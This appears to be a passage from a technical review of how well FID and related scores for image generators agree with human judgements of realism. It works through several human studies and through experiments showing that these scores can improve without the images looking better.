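The stronger case against FID comes from Stein and colleagues, who calculated FID for all 41 of their models with the same software and the same number of images. Some of the pairs in their results are hard to explain away:

| Dataset | Model | Family | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN-Bedroom | Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | ADM | diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
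| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | LDM | diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| FFHQ | Projected GAN | GAN | 3.46 | 12.0% |
| FFHQ | InsGen | GAN | 3.46 | 25.5% |

Diffusion-Projected GAN, which is a GAN despite its name, has the best FID of the eight bedroom models. Yet people spotted its images easily, while they misjudged ADM's images and the matching photographs almost 39% of the time. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL has the second-best FID of 11 models but the lowest human error rate. The two FFHQ models have the same FID to two decimal places, but people made more than twice as many errors with InsGen as with the other.

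These error rates have standard errors of 1.2 to 2.0 percentage points, so the gaps of 13 to 24 points are at least six times the uncertainty in the difference. The study has few models, but a reversed pair like this needs only two, so it is still good evidence.

FID values are less precise than their reported decimal places imply. Stein and colleagues found that changing the filter used to shrink the FFHQ photographs shifted the FID of one model, StyleGAN2-ada, by 1.0. That is more than the difference in FID between Diffusion-Projected GAN and ADM, so a different set-up might put ADM first. FID would still rate the two about equally, whereas people rated them differently.

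The pairs fit a wider pattern that Stein and colleagues found when they grouped the models by family and compared average error rates. Diffusion models did significantly better than GANs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom. The two families did not differ significantly on FFHQ, but only one of the nine models there was a diffusion model.

### Ranking the eight bedroom models

LSUN-Bedroom has few enough models that the rank agreement can be calculated by hand. Each model is ranked by FID (lowest first) and by realism (highest error rate first). The last column gives the squared difference between the two ranks.

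| Model | FID | Human error rate | Rank by FID | Rank by people | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% | 1 | 7 | 36 |
| ADM | 2.20 | 38.7% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Projected GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| StyleGAN | 2.65 | 21.7% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Unleashing Transformers | 3.58 | 20.9% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| iDDPM | 4.54 | 29.7% | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| DDPM | 5.18 | 26.7% | 7 | 3 | 16 |
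| Consistency model | 8.27 | 15.5% | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 98. When there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient for $n$ models with rank differences $d_i$ is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 98}{8 \times 63} = 1 - 1.17 = -0.17.$$

If anything, the two rankings run in opposite directions. With the FIDs that the models' developers reported, Projected GAN moves up to second place and the correlation is −0.33. Neither value differs reliably from zero, since unrelated rankings of eight models often have correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4.

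Two GANs contribute 61 of the total of 98. The diffusion models iDDPM and DDPM contribute another 32, and they rank lower on FID partly because the same two GANs rank above them.

### How much a handful of models can show

Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, recomputed the Pearson correlations for the data of Stein and colleagues, to have something to compare their own score with. For scores that use Inception-v3 features, they found:

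| Dataset | Models | FID | KID | Precision | Size needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.95 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 8 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| FFHQ | 9 | −0.61 | −0.60 | −0.27 | 0.67 |

Perfect agreement with human ratings would be a correlation of −1 for FID and KID and +1 for precision. The correlations have the wrong sign for FID and KID on ImageNet, and for precision on FFHQ. KID does not match human ratings better than FID on any dataset, so dropping the Gaussian assumption while keeping the same features makes little difference. Stein and colleagues report that the Inception Score also fails to correlate strongly with human ratings on the three larger datasets. *GICDM* (2026), which tests a correction for distance-based scores on the same human data, also reports almost no significant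 correlations when the scores use Inception-v3 features.

The last column of the table gives the size a correlation must reach before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, by the usual 5% standard. The threshold depends only on the number of models $n$:

$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n-2+t^2}},$$

where $t$ is a value from standard statistical tables. For 11 models $t$ is 2.26, so $r_{\min}$ is $2.26/\sqrt{9+5.12}$, or 0.60. By this test FID's agreement with people is significant only on CIFAR-10. The FFHQ figure of −0.61 would pass with 11 models but fails with nine.

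A correlation below the threshold does not prove there is no relation. A rough 95% interval for the LSUN-Bedroom correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.62, which is compatible with fairly strong agreement, since negative values indicate agreement here. The ImageNet interval, −0.30 to 0.79, does rule out strong agreement, at least for models like these. Both intervals treat the models as a random sample, but Stein and colleagues chose theirs partly for good FIDs and partly to cover different families.

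With so few points, one model can also decide the result. On ImageNet, the correlation falls from 0.37 to about −0.03 without the strongly guided version of DiT, which has the highest error rate (33.0%) and by far the worst FID (17.24). Stein and colleagues included it on purpose as a realistic model with little variety. On FFHQ, the correlation weakens from about −0.60 to −0.24 without the variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator that does badly on both FID (34.88) and human error rate (8.8%). On LSUN-Bedroom, the correlation becomes positive, at about +0.31, without the consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can generate an image in one step.

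### The effect of a narrow range

The FFHQ case is an example of a general problem. A correlation depends on how different the models are, as well as on how good the score is. Suppose that one part of the human error rate follows FID exactly and has a spread of $S$ percentage points across the models. The rest is unrelated to FID and has a spread of $N$. The size of the correlation is then

$$|r| = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2+N^2}}.$$

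If a study includes everything from blurry failures to the best current models, $S$ might be 12 points and $N$ 4 points, which gives a correlation of 0.95. If it includes only good models, $S$ might shrink to 2 points while $N$ stays at 4, and the correlation drops to 0.45. FID is just as accurate for each model in the second study, but the differences it can detect are now small compared with the ones it misses.

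A narrow range can't be the whole explanation, however. Eight of the CIFAR-10 models have FIDs below 5, and among them the correlation is still about −0.87, even though their error rates only range from 33.6% to 43.7%. The bedroom models' error rates vary much more, from 14.2% to 38.7%, yet have almost no correlation with FID. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this either, because the standard errors account for only about 6% of the variance between the bedroom models.

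CIFAR-10 may be an easier test. Its images are tiny, and five of its 13 models have FIDs above 17 and error rates of about 21% or lower, so any reasonable score would separate those five from the rest.

### A study in which FID did well

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, found much closer agreement. They asked 100 people to judge the photorealism of 5,000 randomly generated images and averaged the results for each model. They noted that FID matched human judgement in most cases, even though they were promoting a different measure of distance.

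Their tables support this. The rank agreement between FID and human scores is about 0.95 for 12 ImageNet models with FIDs from 1.79 to 15.60, 0.9 for five GANs trained on FFHQ, and 0.7 for five trained on photographs of churches. Even among the six best ImageNet models, which all have FIDs below 4 and human scores between 65% and 69%, no model with a higher FID has a better human score.

The exceptions mostly involve Projected GAN. It has the best FID of the church models but only the third-best human score, and on the FFHQ face dataset it has the worst human score despite a better FID than StyleGAN2. Yang and colleagues checked these cases by showing people sets of images from two models and asking which set was more plausible. People chose StyleGAN2 over Projected GAN 55% of the time on faces, and Aided-GAN over Projected GAN 57% of the time on churches. They chose two versions of ICGAN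 equally often, although one had an FID of 15.60 and the other 7.50.

Both studies found that Projected GAN looks worse than its FID implies, but they disagree about StyleGAN-XL. In Yang and colleagues' study, it tied with DiT on ImageNet, at 67% each, and came first on FFHQ. In Stein and colleagues' study, its error rate on ImageNet was about half of DiT's, and it came seventh of nine on FFHQ. Across the six ImageNet models that appear in both studies, the rank agreement between the two groups of human raters is about −0.1.

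Six models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that figure, but it changes what "agrees with human judgement" can mean. Stein and colleagues gave their participants practice and feedback on every answer, and they criticised Yang and colleagues for not training people first. StyleGAN-XL's images may look realistic at first glance but not on closer inspection, in which case FID would be tracking the first impression. Nobody has tested this by running both procedures on the same images. Until someone does, Stein and colleagues' results deserve more weight on the question of realism, because their task has right answers and they report the uncertainty for every model.

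### One GAN during its training

Comparisons between published models vary the architecture, training method and sampling settings all at once. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) kept these fixed and followed a single face generator through training. They trained CGS-GAN, a recent GAN for human heads, on a cleaned version of FFHQ and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at different stages. They kept 24 checkpoints, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68, and took 30 faces from each. Adding 720 real photographs gave a total of 1,440 images.

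Twenty people aged 22 to 39 took part in person. The researchers excluded a twenty-first participant who had misunderstood the instructions. Each image appeared for 350 milliseconds, and the participant then pressed a key for "real" or "fake" as quickly and accurately as possible. Everyone saw every image once, in random order, which took 30 to 40 minutes.

People called fewer faces real as FID rose. In a statistical model that accounted for each person's general tendency to answer "real", each additional FID point cut the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. For example, someone with an even chance of calling a face real at an FID of 5 would do so only about 17% of the time at an FID of 10. People also took longer to call a face fake when it came from a good checkpoint, while the time they took to call a face real hardly depended on FID. Nierula and colleagues interpret the slower answers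 as a sign of lower confidence. They also report that people called the high-quality generated faces real more often, on average, than the actual photographs.

The participants often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.301 (1 means raters always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance). They disagreed most about faces from the good checkpoints and largely agreed that those from the bad checkpoints were fake. This disagreement is a reason to distrust comparisons that rely on one to three raters, which Nierula and colleagues say are common in earlier work on FID.

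Several design choices make the agreement look better than it might be in practice. The researchers kept a checkpoint only if its FID was lower than that of every checkpoint already kept. FID therefore falls steadily with training time in their data, and counting training steps would have ranked the 24 checkpoints equally well. The rule also removed the most informative cases, where FID gets worse although the faces look better, or the reverse. The statistical model included the real photographs, with an FID of 0, and these account for half of all answers. The model also treats answers about the same checkpoint as separate evidence, so it overstates the precision of the result. The main trend is still credible, since faces from the worst checkpoints looked plainly fake, but the study is a weak test of whether FID could be used to choose between two neighbouring checkpoints.

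### The claim about blind spots

Nierula and colleagues also conclude that FID has "systematic blind spots" for small flaws that matter to people. Among faces whose ratings did not fit their checkpoint's FID, they found three kinds of problem: unnatural skin texture, badly generated glasses, and faces that are coherent overall but slightly wrong around the eyes. Malformed glasses made people reject faces from checkpoints with a good (low) FID, and convincing glasses made people accept faces from checkpoints with a poor FID. The highly rated faces from low-FID checkpoints had no glasses.

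This evidence does not establish the claim, because all 30 faces from a checkpoint carry the FID of the whole checkpoint. *Approximating Human Judgment of Generated Image Quality* (2019) had already pointed out that rating single images requires a different kind of measure. A generator with an FID of 4.68 can produce mostly excellent faces and an occasional one with misshapen glasses. People are right to reject that face, but the FID may still be accurate for the set as a whole.

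Some of the most extreme of the 720 faces will also be extreme by chance, because each face got only 20 answers. If people in general would accept a face half the time, its measured rate can easily be 10 points higher or lower. Nierula and colleagues also don't report how often people's answers about faces with and without glasses disagreed with the score of the checkpoint that produced them.

Yang and colleagues mapped which parts of a face picture influence the score most, and found that Inception-v3 and similar networks concentrate on objects such as hats, microphones and sunglasses instead of the face. This gives some reason to doubt Nierula and colleagues' suggestion that Inception-v3 gives eyewear too little weight. The finding is more consistent with a blind spot for skin texture than with one for glasses.

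A proper test would compare whole sets. One could take 50,000 faces from one checkpoint, replace every face with malformed glasses with one that has good glasses, and calculate FID again. If people found the new set clearly more realistic but FID barely changed, that would show that FID is insensitive to a flaw people notice. The FFHQ pair from Stein and colleagues comes closer to such evidence, since people rate the whole sets from InsGen and Projected GAN very differently even though their FIDs are equal.

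### Large differences, small differences and different families

Most of these results make sense if FID reflects large differences in quality and progress within one line of models, but is unreliable for comparing good models of different kinds. The early CIFAR-10 models, the FFHQ autoencoder and the first checkpoints of CGS-GAN all get poor FID scores, and people also judge them to be bad.

FID also ranks diffusion models fairly well. The three on LSUN-Bedroom are in the same order by FID (2.20, 4.54 and 5.18) as by error rate (38.7%, 29.7% and 26.7%). Without the strongly guided DiT, the five diffusion models on ImageNet have a rank agreement of 0.8, and FID reverses only pairs whose error rates are within about two points of each other. But turning up DiT's guidance made its pictures more realistic and raised its FID from 2.80 to 17.24, so FID can misrank even two settings of the same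 model.

FID follows human ratings less closely among GANs. StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN have almost the same error rate on ImageNet, 15.3% and 15.8%, but FIDs of 2.91 and 7.94. Many of the mismatches involve Projected GAN and two models that build on it, Diffusion-Projected GAN and StyleGAN-XL. All three use a pretrained image network during training, which may improve their FID more than their images. Excluding them raises the rank agreement from −0.17 to 0.54 on LSUN-Bedroom and from 0.42 to 0.79 on FFHQ. On ImageNet it rises from −0.15 to 0.04, and to 0.43 if the guided DiT is also excluded. These figures need caution, since one can always improve a correlation by removing the models that fit worst. Still, they suggest that FID's failures are concentrated in a few recognisable kinds of model.

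Small FID differences can also be invisible to people. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), 30 raters compared collages of 36 faces from a diffusion model with collages from a faster model that imitates it in a single step. The faster model had a worse FID, but the raters struggled to see a meaningful difference. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) found that, for satellite images, scores of this type are very sensitive to low-level changes that hardly affect how real an image looks.

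The newest comparison covers generators from 2025 and 2026 as well as older ones. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people which of two images had the more realistic texture and used their 4,800 choices to rank ImageNet generators. The correlation with this ranking was +0.467 for FID, which is the wrong direction, and −0.100 for KID. On a separate collection of images that other people had already rated for realness, the correlations were +0.269 for FID and −0.093 for KID. Texture is only one part of realism. The researchers also used only 1,000 real images as the reference, too few for a stable estimate of a 2,048 by 2,048 covariance matrix, so these results may understate how well FID does when computed normally.

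Xu and colleagues also computed FID in the normal way, with 50,000 images from each of 12 generators. Eight have FIDs between 1.48 and 2.37. The best, RAR-XXL, scores 1.482, slightly better than a second set of real photographs at 1.491. KID ranks StyleGAN-XL first, although it came last for realism on ImageNet in Stein and colleagues' study. Most current generators differ in kind but hardly at all in FID, so a lead of a few tenths of a point is very weak evidence of which one produces more realistic pictures.

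## Why images that look wrong can score well

Diffusion-Projected GAN has a better FID than ADM for bedroom images, although people identified its images as fake far more easily. This can happen because the scores compare a classifier's outputs rather than the pictures themselves, and the classifier can discard anything that doesn't help to name the main object. Several researchers have measured how far they can improve a score on purpose without improving the images.

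### Near-perfect Inception Scores from random pixels

A generator can reach the Inception Score's maximum of 1,000 by repeating one confidently classified image for each class, whether or not those images look real.

*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) describes a generator that produces images that look wrong but score well. It starts with an image of random pixels and a target class. Because Inception-v3 is differentiable, the generator can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the target class more probable. It changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the probability, repeats this 100 times, outputs the image and moves on to the next class. The resulting images had an Inception Score of 986.10. Researchers call images altered in this way adversarial examples.

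Barratt and Sharma then started from the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 instead of random pixels. The altered images scored about 900, but looked no more natural than the GAN's originals. The highest published scores at the time were around 10.

The score can also favour unrealistic output from ordinary generators, which do not search for adversarial examples. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, the real data are numbers from two equally common classes, which follow bell curves centred at −1 and 1, each with a variance of 2. The classes overlap heavily, so even an ideal classifier often gives both a substantial probability, and the real data score only about 1.2 out of a possible 2. A generator that spreads its numbers evenly between −100 and 100 scores about 1.97. Nearly all of its output lies far outside the real range, but it scores well because the further a number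 is from zero, the higher the probability the classifier gives to one class.

For ImageNet, *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports an Inception Score of 232.2 for real validation photographs and 399.4 for one version of a small generator. Real photographs are often cluttered or ambiguous, so a generator can score higher by producing pictures that are easier to classify.

The score is on even weaker ground with CIFAR-10, the dataset for which Salimans and colleagues introduced it. For the average CIFAR-10 photograph, Barratt and Sharma found that the class probabilities are about as uncertain as an even choice among 25 classes. The equivalent figure is about 4 for ImageNet photographs and 91 for random pixels. The ten most frequent predictions for CIFAR-10 include "threshing machine" and "milk can", which are not among its ten kinds of animal and vehicle. (They also include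 "sorrel", which the paper takes for the garden herb. In ImageNet it is a horse, so that prediction is often right.)

Scores also depend on the software used to compute them. Two copies of Inception-v3 with almost the same accuracy gave the same CIFAR-10 photographs scores of 9.7 and 10.9, a difference at least as large as many claimed improvements.

### Features one step away from the class names

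FID compares generated images with real ones, so a set of adversarial noise would not automatically get a good score. But its features are only one linear step away from the class scores $s = Wf + b$, where $f$ is the list of features, $W$ a fixed table of weights and $b$ a fixed list of offsets. The mean and covariance of the class scores then follow directly from those of the features:

$$\mu_s = W\mu_f + b, \qquad \Sigma_s = W\Sigma_f W^{\top}.$$

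A set of generated faces that matches the real faces perfectly on FID must therefore also match them on the average score for "seat belt", on how much that score varies, and on how it rises and falls with the score for "bow tie". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used the class scores to calculate the Fréchet distance for many versions of StyleGAN2 saved during training. The results correlated almost perfectly with ordinary FID.

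This matters more because the classes don't describe what people look at. ImageNet has no class for a person or a face, so Inception-v3 can only score a portrait for other things, such as clothing and accessories. It also wasn't trained to keep information that doesn't help tell the 1,000 classes apart.

The researchers wanted to see which parts of a picture FID depends on most, but a single image has no FID. They therefore fixed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and calculated how strongly FID would respond to small changes in the network's 2,048 feature maps for that image. They then added up the maps, weighted by this sensitivity, to get a coarse 8-by-8 heatmap, which they enlarged to the size of the picture.

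For FFHQ portraits, the most sensitive areas were usually outside the face. They closely matched where the classifier's top guess, such as a seat belt, bow tie or graduation cap, would appear. The average heatmap for 50,000 generated portraits showed the same pattern, consistent with Yang and colleagues' maps of hats and microphones. The results were better for pictures of cats because ImageNet has several cat classes, although background objects such as washbasins still had some influence.

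Heatmaps like these can mislead, so the researchers also tested them by adding noise to either the more sensitive or the less sensitive half of each image's pixels. FID rose more when the noise was in the more sensitive half. This supports the heatmaps, though they show only where a change would affect FID, not whether FID would rise or fall.

### Lowering FID without changing any image

If FID depends heavily on ImageNet classes, a developer should be able to lower it just by matching the classes of the real images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first tested this using the class the classifier ranked highest for each image. They counted how many of 50,000 real portraits fell into each class, then drew portraits from StyleGAN2 and discarded any whose class had already reached that count. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70 (11.3%). The Fréchet distance in CLIP features, which do not come from ImageNet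 classes, fell by only 0.7%.

Their second experiment aimed at all the features at once. They generated 250,000 candidate portraits and gave each a weight $w_i$, initially the same for all. With $f_i$ for the features of candidate $i$, the weighted mean and covariance are

$$\mu_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \Sigma_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-\mu_g(w))(f_i-\mu_g(w))^{\top}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

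They put these into the formula for FID and adjusted the weights in about 100,000 small steps to minimize the result. They then drew 50,000 portraits with probabilities proportional to the weights, allowing repeats. This changed only the selection of portraits, not the generator or the individual images.

| Images | FID, random draw | FID, classes matched | FID, weighted draw | Change in CLIP distance, weighted draw |
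|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −4.3% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −10.7% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −5.4% |
| Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −11.1% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −4.9% |

For faces, FID fell by 66%. An improvement that large would normally count as a breakthrough and be obvious at a glance, but the researchers saw no clear difference between the weighted selection and a random one. Visible flaws were about equally common among the 10% of portraits with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest, so the weighting hadn't simply removed the failures.

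The features cause this more than the Gaussian assumption does. The same weights cut KID on faces by 87.5%, and by 88.1% with a different kernel that covers differences of every order. They also cut the Fréchet distance by 37% when it was computed with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, so the effect carries over to a network that wasn't used to choose them.

Some of the improvement may have been real. FID is meant to compare whole sets of images, so if 3% of real portraits show a graduation cap and only 1% of the generated ones do, correcting that share makes the set a better match even though no face looks better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept that there may have been a minor improvement, and the drop of about 11% in CLIP distance for cats and places is consistent with that. They also judged the images themselves, without a panel of raters. Almost any score would fall if 250,000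 weights were tuned to lower it. The experiment is good evidence that FID can fall a long way without visible progress, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

### Training a generator to lower FID

The weights only selected among existing images, whereas *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* trains the generator itself to lower FID. A stable FID needs tens of thousands of images, but a training step can handle only about a thousand. The method therefore keeps running averages of the features from recent steps, calculates FID from those, and adjusts the generator through the current images alone.

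Training a one-step ImageNet generator this way lowered its FID from 3.31 to 0.81, less than half the 1.68 that real validation photographs get. Its pictures improved, but the researchers found better-formed objects in versions trained on the features of newer networks, even though those versions had FIDs between 4.89 and 7.71, worse than that of the generator they started from.

Training on FID seems to have harmed the model in one setting, where the averages included too many outdated images. FID improved from 3.31 to 1.22, but a broader score worsened from 13.70 to 17.67. The broader score divides the Fréchet distance from each of six networks by the value for real photographs, then averages the results.

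The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of images. The generator that did best against real photographs had been trained on Inception-v3 and two newer networks together, which gave it an FID of 0.77. People preferred its images to those from the version without this training, but they still chose the real photographs more often. FID ranks the generator's images above the real photographs.

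### Projected GAN and StyleGAN2

Some generators benefit unintentionally from the link with ImageNet. The clearest case is Projected GAN, which had a much lower human error rate on FFHQ than InsGen at the same FID. An ordinary discriminator learns from pixels, but in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) first pass the images through a fixed, pretrained network. Several discriminators then learn to separate real from generated images using features from four of the network's layers. They prove that, in the ideal case, the generated images end up matching the real ones in those features.

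This is close to what FID measures, so the researchers used EfficientNet instead of Inception-v3. But EfficientNet is also an ImageNet classifier, trained on the same 1,000 classes.

On photographs of churches, Projected GAN beat StyleGAN2's best FID after training on 1.1 million images, compared with 88 million for StyleGAN2. On the FFHQ face dataset, it reached 3.39, against 3.62. Yet Sauer and colleagues reported that some of the faces had wrong proportions and other flaws, and that some generated animals were well-drawn heads that seemed to float on a blurry background. The researchers suspected that the pretrained network was responsible, since removing a picture's background reduces a classifier's accuracy only slightly.

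Kynkäänniemi and colleagues repeated the comparison on FFHQ. They trained Projected FastGAN, the version with a small, fast generator, and compared it with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and recall. The faces from Projected FastGAN were clearly more distorted in unselected samples. Its distance in CLIP features was also much worse, which agrees with what people see and with a preference study by Sauer and colleagues. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that information about ImageNet classes leaks from the pretrained network into the generator, which reproduces the accessories and backgrounds that FID is sensitive to. The same thing may have happened with StyleGAN-XL, which had a good FID but a low human error rate.

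The leak is plausible but probably isn't the whole explanation. Sauer and colleagues also trained Projected GANs on images of churches using two versions of the same network, one trained on ImageNet classes and the other on captioned images as part of CLIP. FID was 4.40 with the ImageNet version and 3.80 with the CLIP version. If knowledge of ImageNet classes explained the lower FID, the ImageNet version should have given the lower score. Sauer and colleagues attribute most of their gains to greater variety, as measured by recall. That would be a legitimate reason for a lower FID, although recall also relies on the features of an ImageNet classifier.

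Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful. They say that a high FID is a fairly reliable sign of failed training, that FID is dependable for tracking a model's progress during training, and that when tuning a model's settings lowers its FID, the results usually look better. They are wary of using FID to compare models that differ in architecture or training method, especially if an ImageNet network helped train one of them. In such cases they advise checking the result with a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

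Their evidence for this defence is thin, as it rests on conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 generative models. Still, the part about training fits the results of Nierula and colleagues. The part about settings needs an exception for guidance, which FID misjudged for DiT. It also cannot apply to a generator trained on FID itself.

### Texture and local shape

ImageNet classifiers seem to rely more on texture than on shape, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues give as another reason to doubt the features. The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as Inception-v3.) The researchers used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks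 then sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the first Inception network. The test did not include Inception-v3.

Networks apparently do not need shape to classify ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues also report that a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how the patches fit together, had the right class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The training images also affect how much a network relies on shape. After training on a version of ImageNet in which random painting styles replaced the original textures, ResNet-50 chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

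Later work has weakened the claim about texture. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) notes that the texture in these mixed images covers the background as well as the object. When the researchers made the background white and then gradually restored its texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

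Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, instead of setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They either smoothed away texture or cut the picture into squares and shuffled them. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture. It kept 83% when they shuffled nine large squares, which destroys the overall shape, but only 28% with 36 small ones, which also breaks up the parts of the object. People kept 76% in that last test. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, so the way the older networks were trained explains much of the weakness.

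This evidence suggests that the older classifiers depend mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, rather than on texture itself. The difference matters less for FID than it might seem, because under either account a picture can keep most of what the network uses while its parts are in the wrong places. A generator that draws convincing eyes, skin and hair but puts the face together badly could still produce features close to those of real images.

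That last step is an inference, because both studies tested how well networks name objects and did not measure how FID responds to badly assembled ones. Naming an object is also a different task from judging whether its picture is real. People can often recognise a dog in a photo that has been cut into squares and shuffled, but they would not mistake the result for an intact photo. A network could process shapes exactly as people do and still keep too little information to judge realism.

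*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that training for recognition makes features insensitive to texture, sharpness and local coherence, because a blurry image of a dog should still be classified as a dog. This seems to contradict the texture findings, but both can be true if a network uses texture to tell fur from brick while its features don't reflect whether the fur is well drawn. That would fit Nierula and colleagues' complaint about unnatural skin, although their data could not show that FID misses it.

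### Averaging away position

Even if the network registers where each part of a face is, FID uses very little of that information, because each feature is an average over the 64 cells of a map:

$$f_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} A^k_{ij},$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Rearranging the 64 values in any way leaves $f_k$ exactly the same. Some information about position survives, because each cell responds to a large part of the picture and moving an eye changes the values themselves.

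Averaging also dilutes small flaws, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* notes. If a malformed hand changes one of the 64 cells in a map by $\delta$, the averaged feature changes by $\delta/64$. If one image in ten has such a hand, each with the same effect, the average over the whole set changes by $\delta/640$. FID squares this difference, so the flaw adds about $\delta^2/410{,}000$ to the first term of the distance. A slight colour cast that changed every cell of every image by $\delta$ would add $\delta^2$, although people would probably notice the hand first.

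Some experimental evidence suggests that position has little effect on FID. In *Discriminator Feature-based Inference by Recycling the Discriminator of GANs* (2018), researchers shifted real images by random amounts and compared them with the originals. FID stayed below 2 with one method of filling the exposed edge, but rose noticeably when the edge was filled with mirrored pixels. It apparently responded to the unnatural edge and hardly at all to the shift. The researchers counted this as an advantage, which is reasonable for whole pictures, since a photograph taken slightly further to the left is just as real. It would be a disadvantage if only the left eye of a face had moved, but their experiment did not test this.

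One attempted remedy is spatial FID (sFID), which Nash and colleagues introduced in 2021. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes how it adds features from an earlier layer of Inception-v3 without averaging them. It uses only the first seven maps of that layer, each with 17 by 17 cells, for a total of 2,023 numbers, about as many as in ordinary FID. Developers still report sFID alongside FID, as in *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026), but seven maps out of several hundred can describe only a small part of what appears at each location in an image.

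Keeping all the information in the features isn't practical either. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues explain that the feature sets known to match people's sense of how similar two images are contain about six million numbers per image, partly because they keep the position of each feature. A covariance table for six million features would have about 18 trillion distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from any realistic number of images.

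### How much of FID is about composition

The experiments on faces show what can influence FID. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* takes one actual FID value and works out which differences it consists of. The Fréchet distance has a second interpretation that makes this possible. Imagine moving each point of the real bell curve so that together the points form the generated one, while keeping the average squared distance travelled as small as possible. That smallest average is the Fréchet distance. If $T(x)$ is the place where point $x$ ends up, the part of the distance along a direction $w$ is

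$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x - T(x))\right)^2\right].$$

A direction here is a fixed mixture of the 2,048 features. For any 2,048 directions at right angles to each other, their contributions add up exactly to the full distance.

The researchers compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model from 2022, with 30,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, and FID was 14.6. One direction accounted for 24.0% of that, or about 3.5 points, and the next two largest accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. If all directions had contributed equally, each would have accounted for about 0.05%.

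To interpret the main direction, they listed 24 photographic properties, including brightness, depth of field and simplicity of composition. For each property, they used CLIP to select the 10% of real photographs that had the most of it and the 10% that had the least. The difference between the two groups' average Inception features gives a direction for that property. A mixture of these directions dominated by simple composition came closest to the main direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect match). The generated images were shifted by about 0.7 standard deviations towards pictures with a single clear subject, while the COCO photographs were more cluttered.

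The 24% figure needs two qualifications. First, it is no surprise that one direction stands out, because the main direction is almost identical to the difference between the two averages, which always lies along a single direction, whatever its cause. Second, the direction for simple composition alone, without the rest of the mixture, accounts for only 10.9% of FID. Composition is the best single label for the difference, but it describes only part of it.

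A tendency toward simple compositions is a real mismatch with COCO, and FID should count it, but it has little to do with whether a picture looks real. Removing the shift along this one direction would lower FID from 14.6 to about 11 without improving any hands or faces. A generator that drew worse hands but more cluttered scenes could therefore get a better FID.

Better images can also get worse scores. Raising the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50 improved the model's ImageReward score but also raised its FID. The main direction accounted for two thirds of that rise, as the pictures moved further towards single subjects. The researchers found a similar main direction in DINOv2 features, where it made up 14.0% of the distance, so changing the network does not remove the problem.

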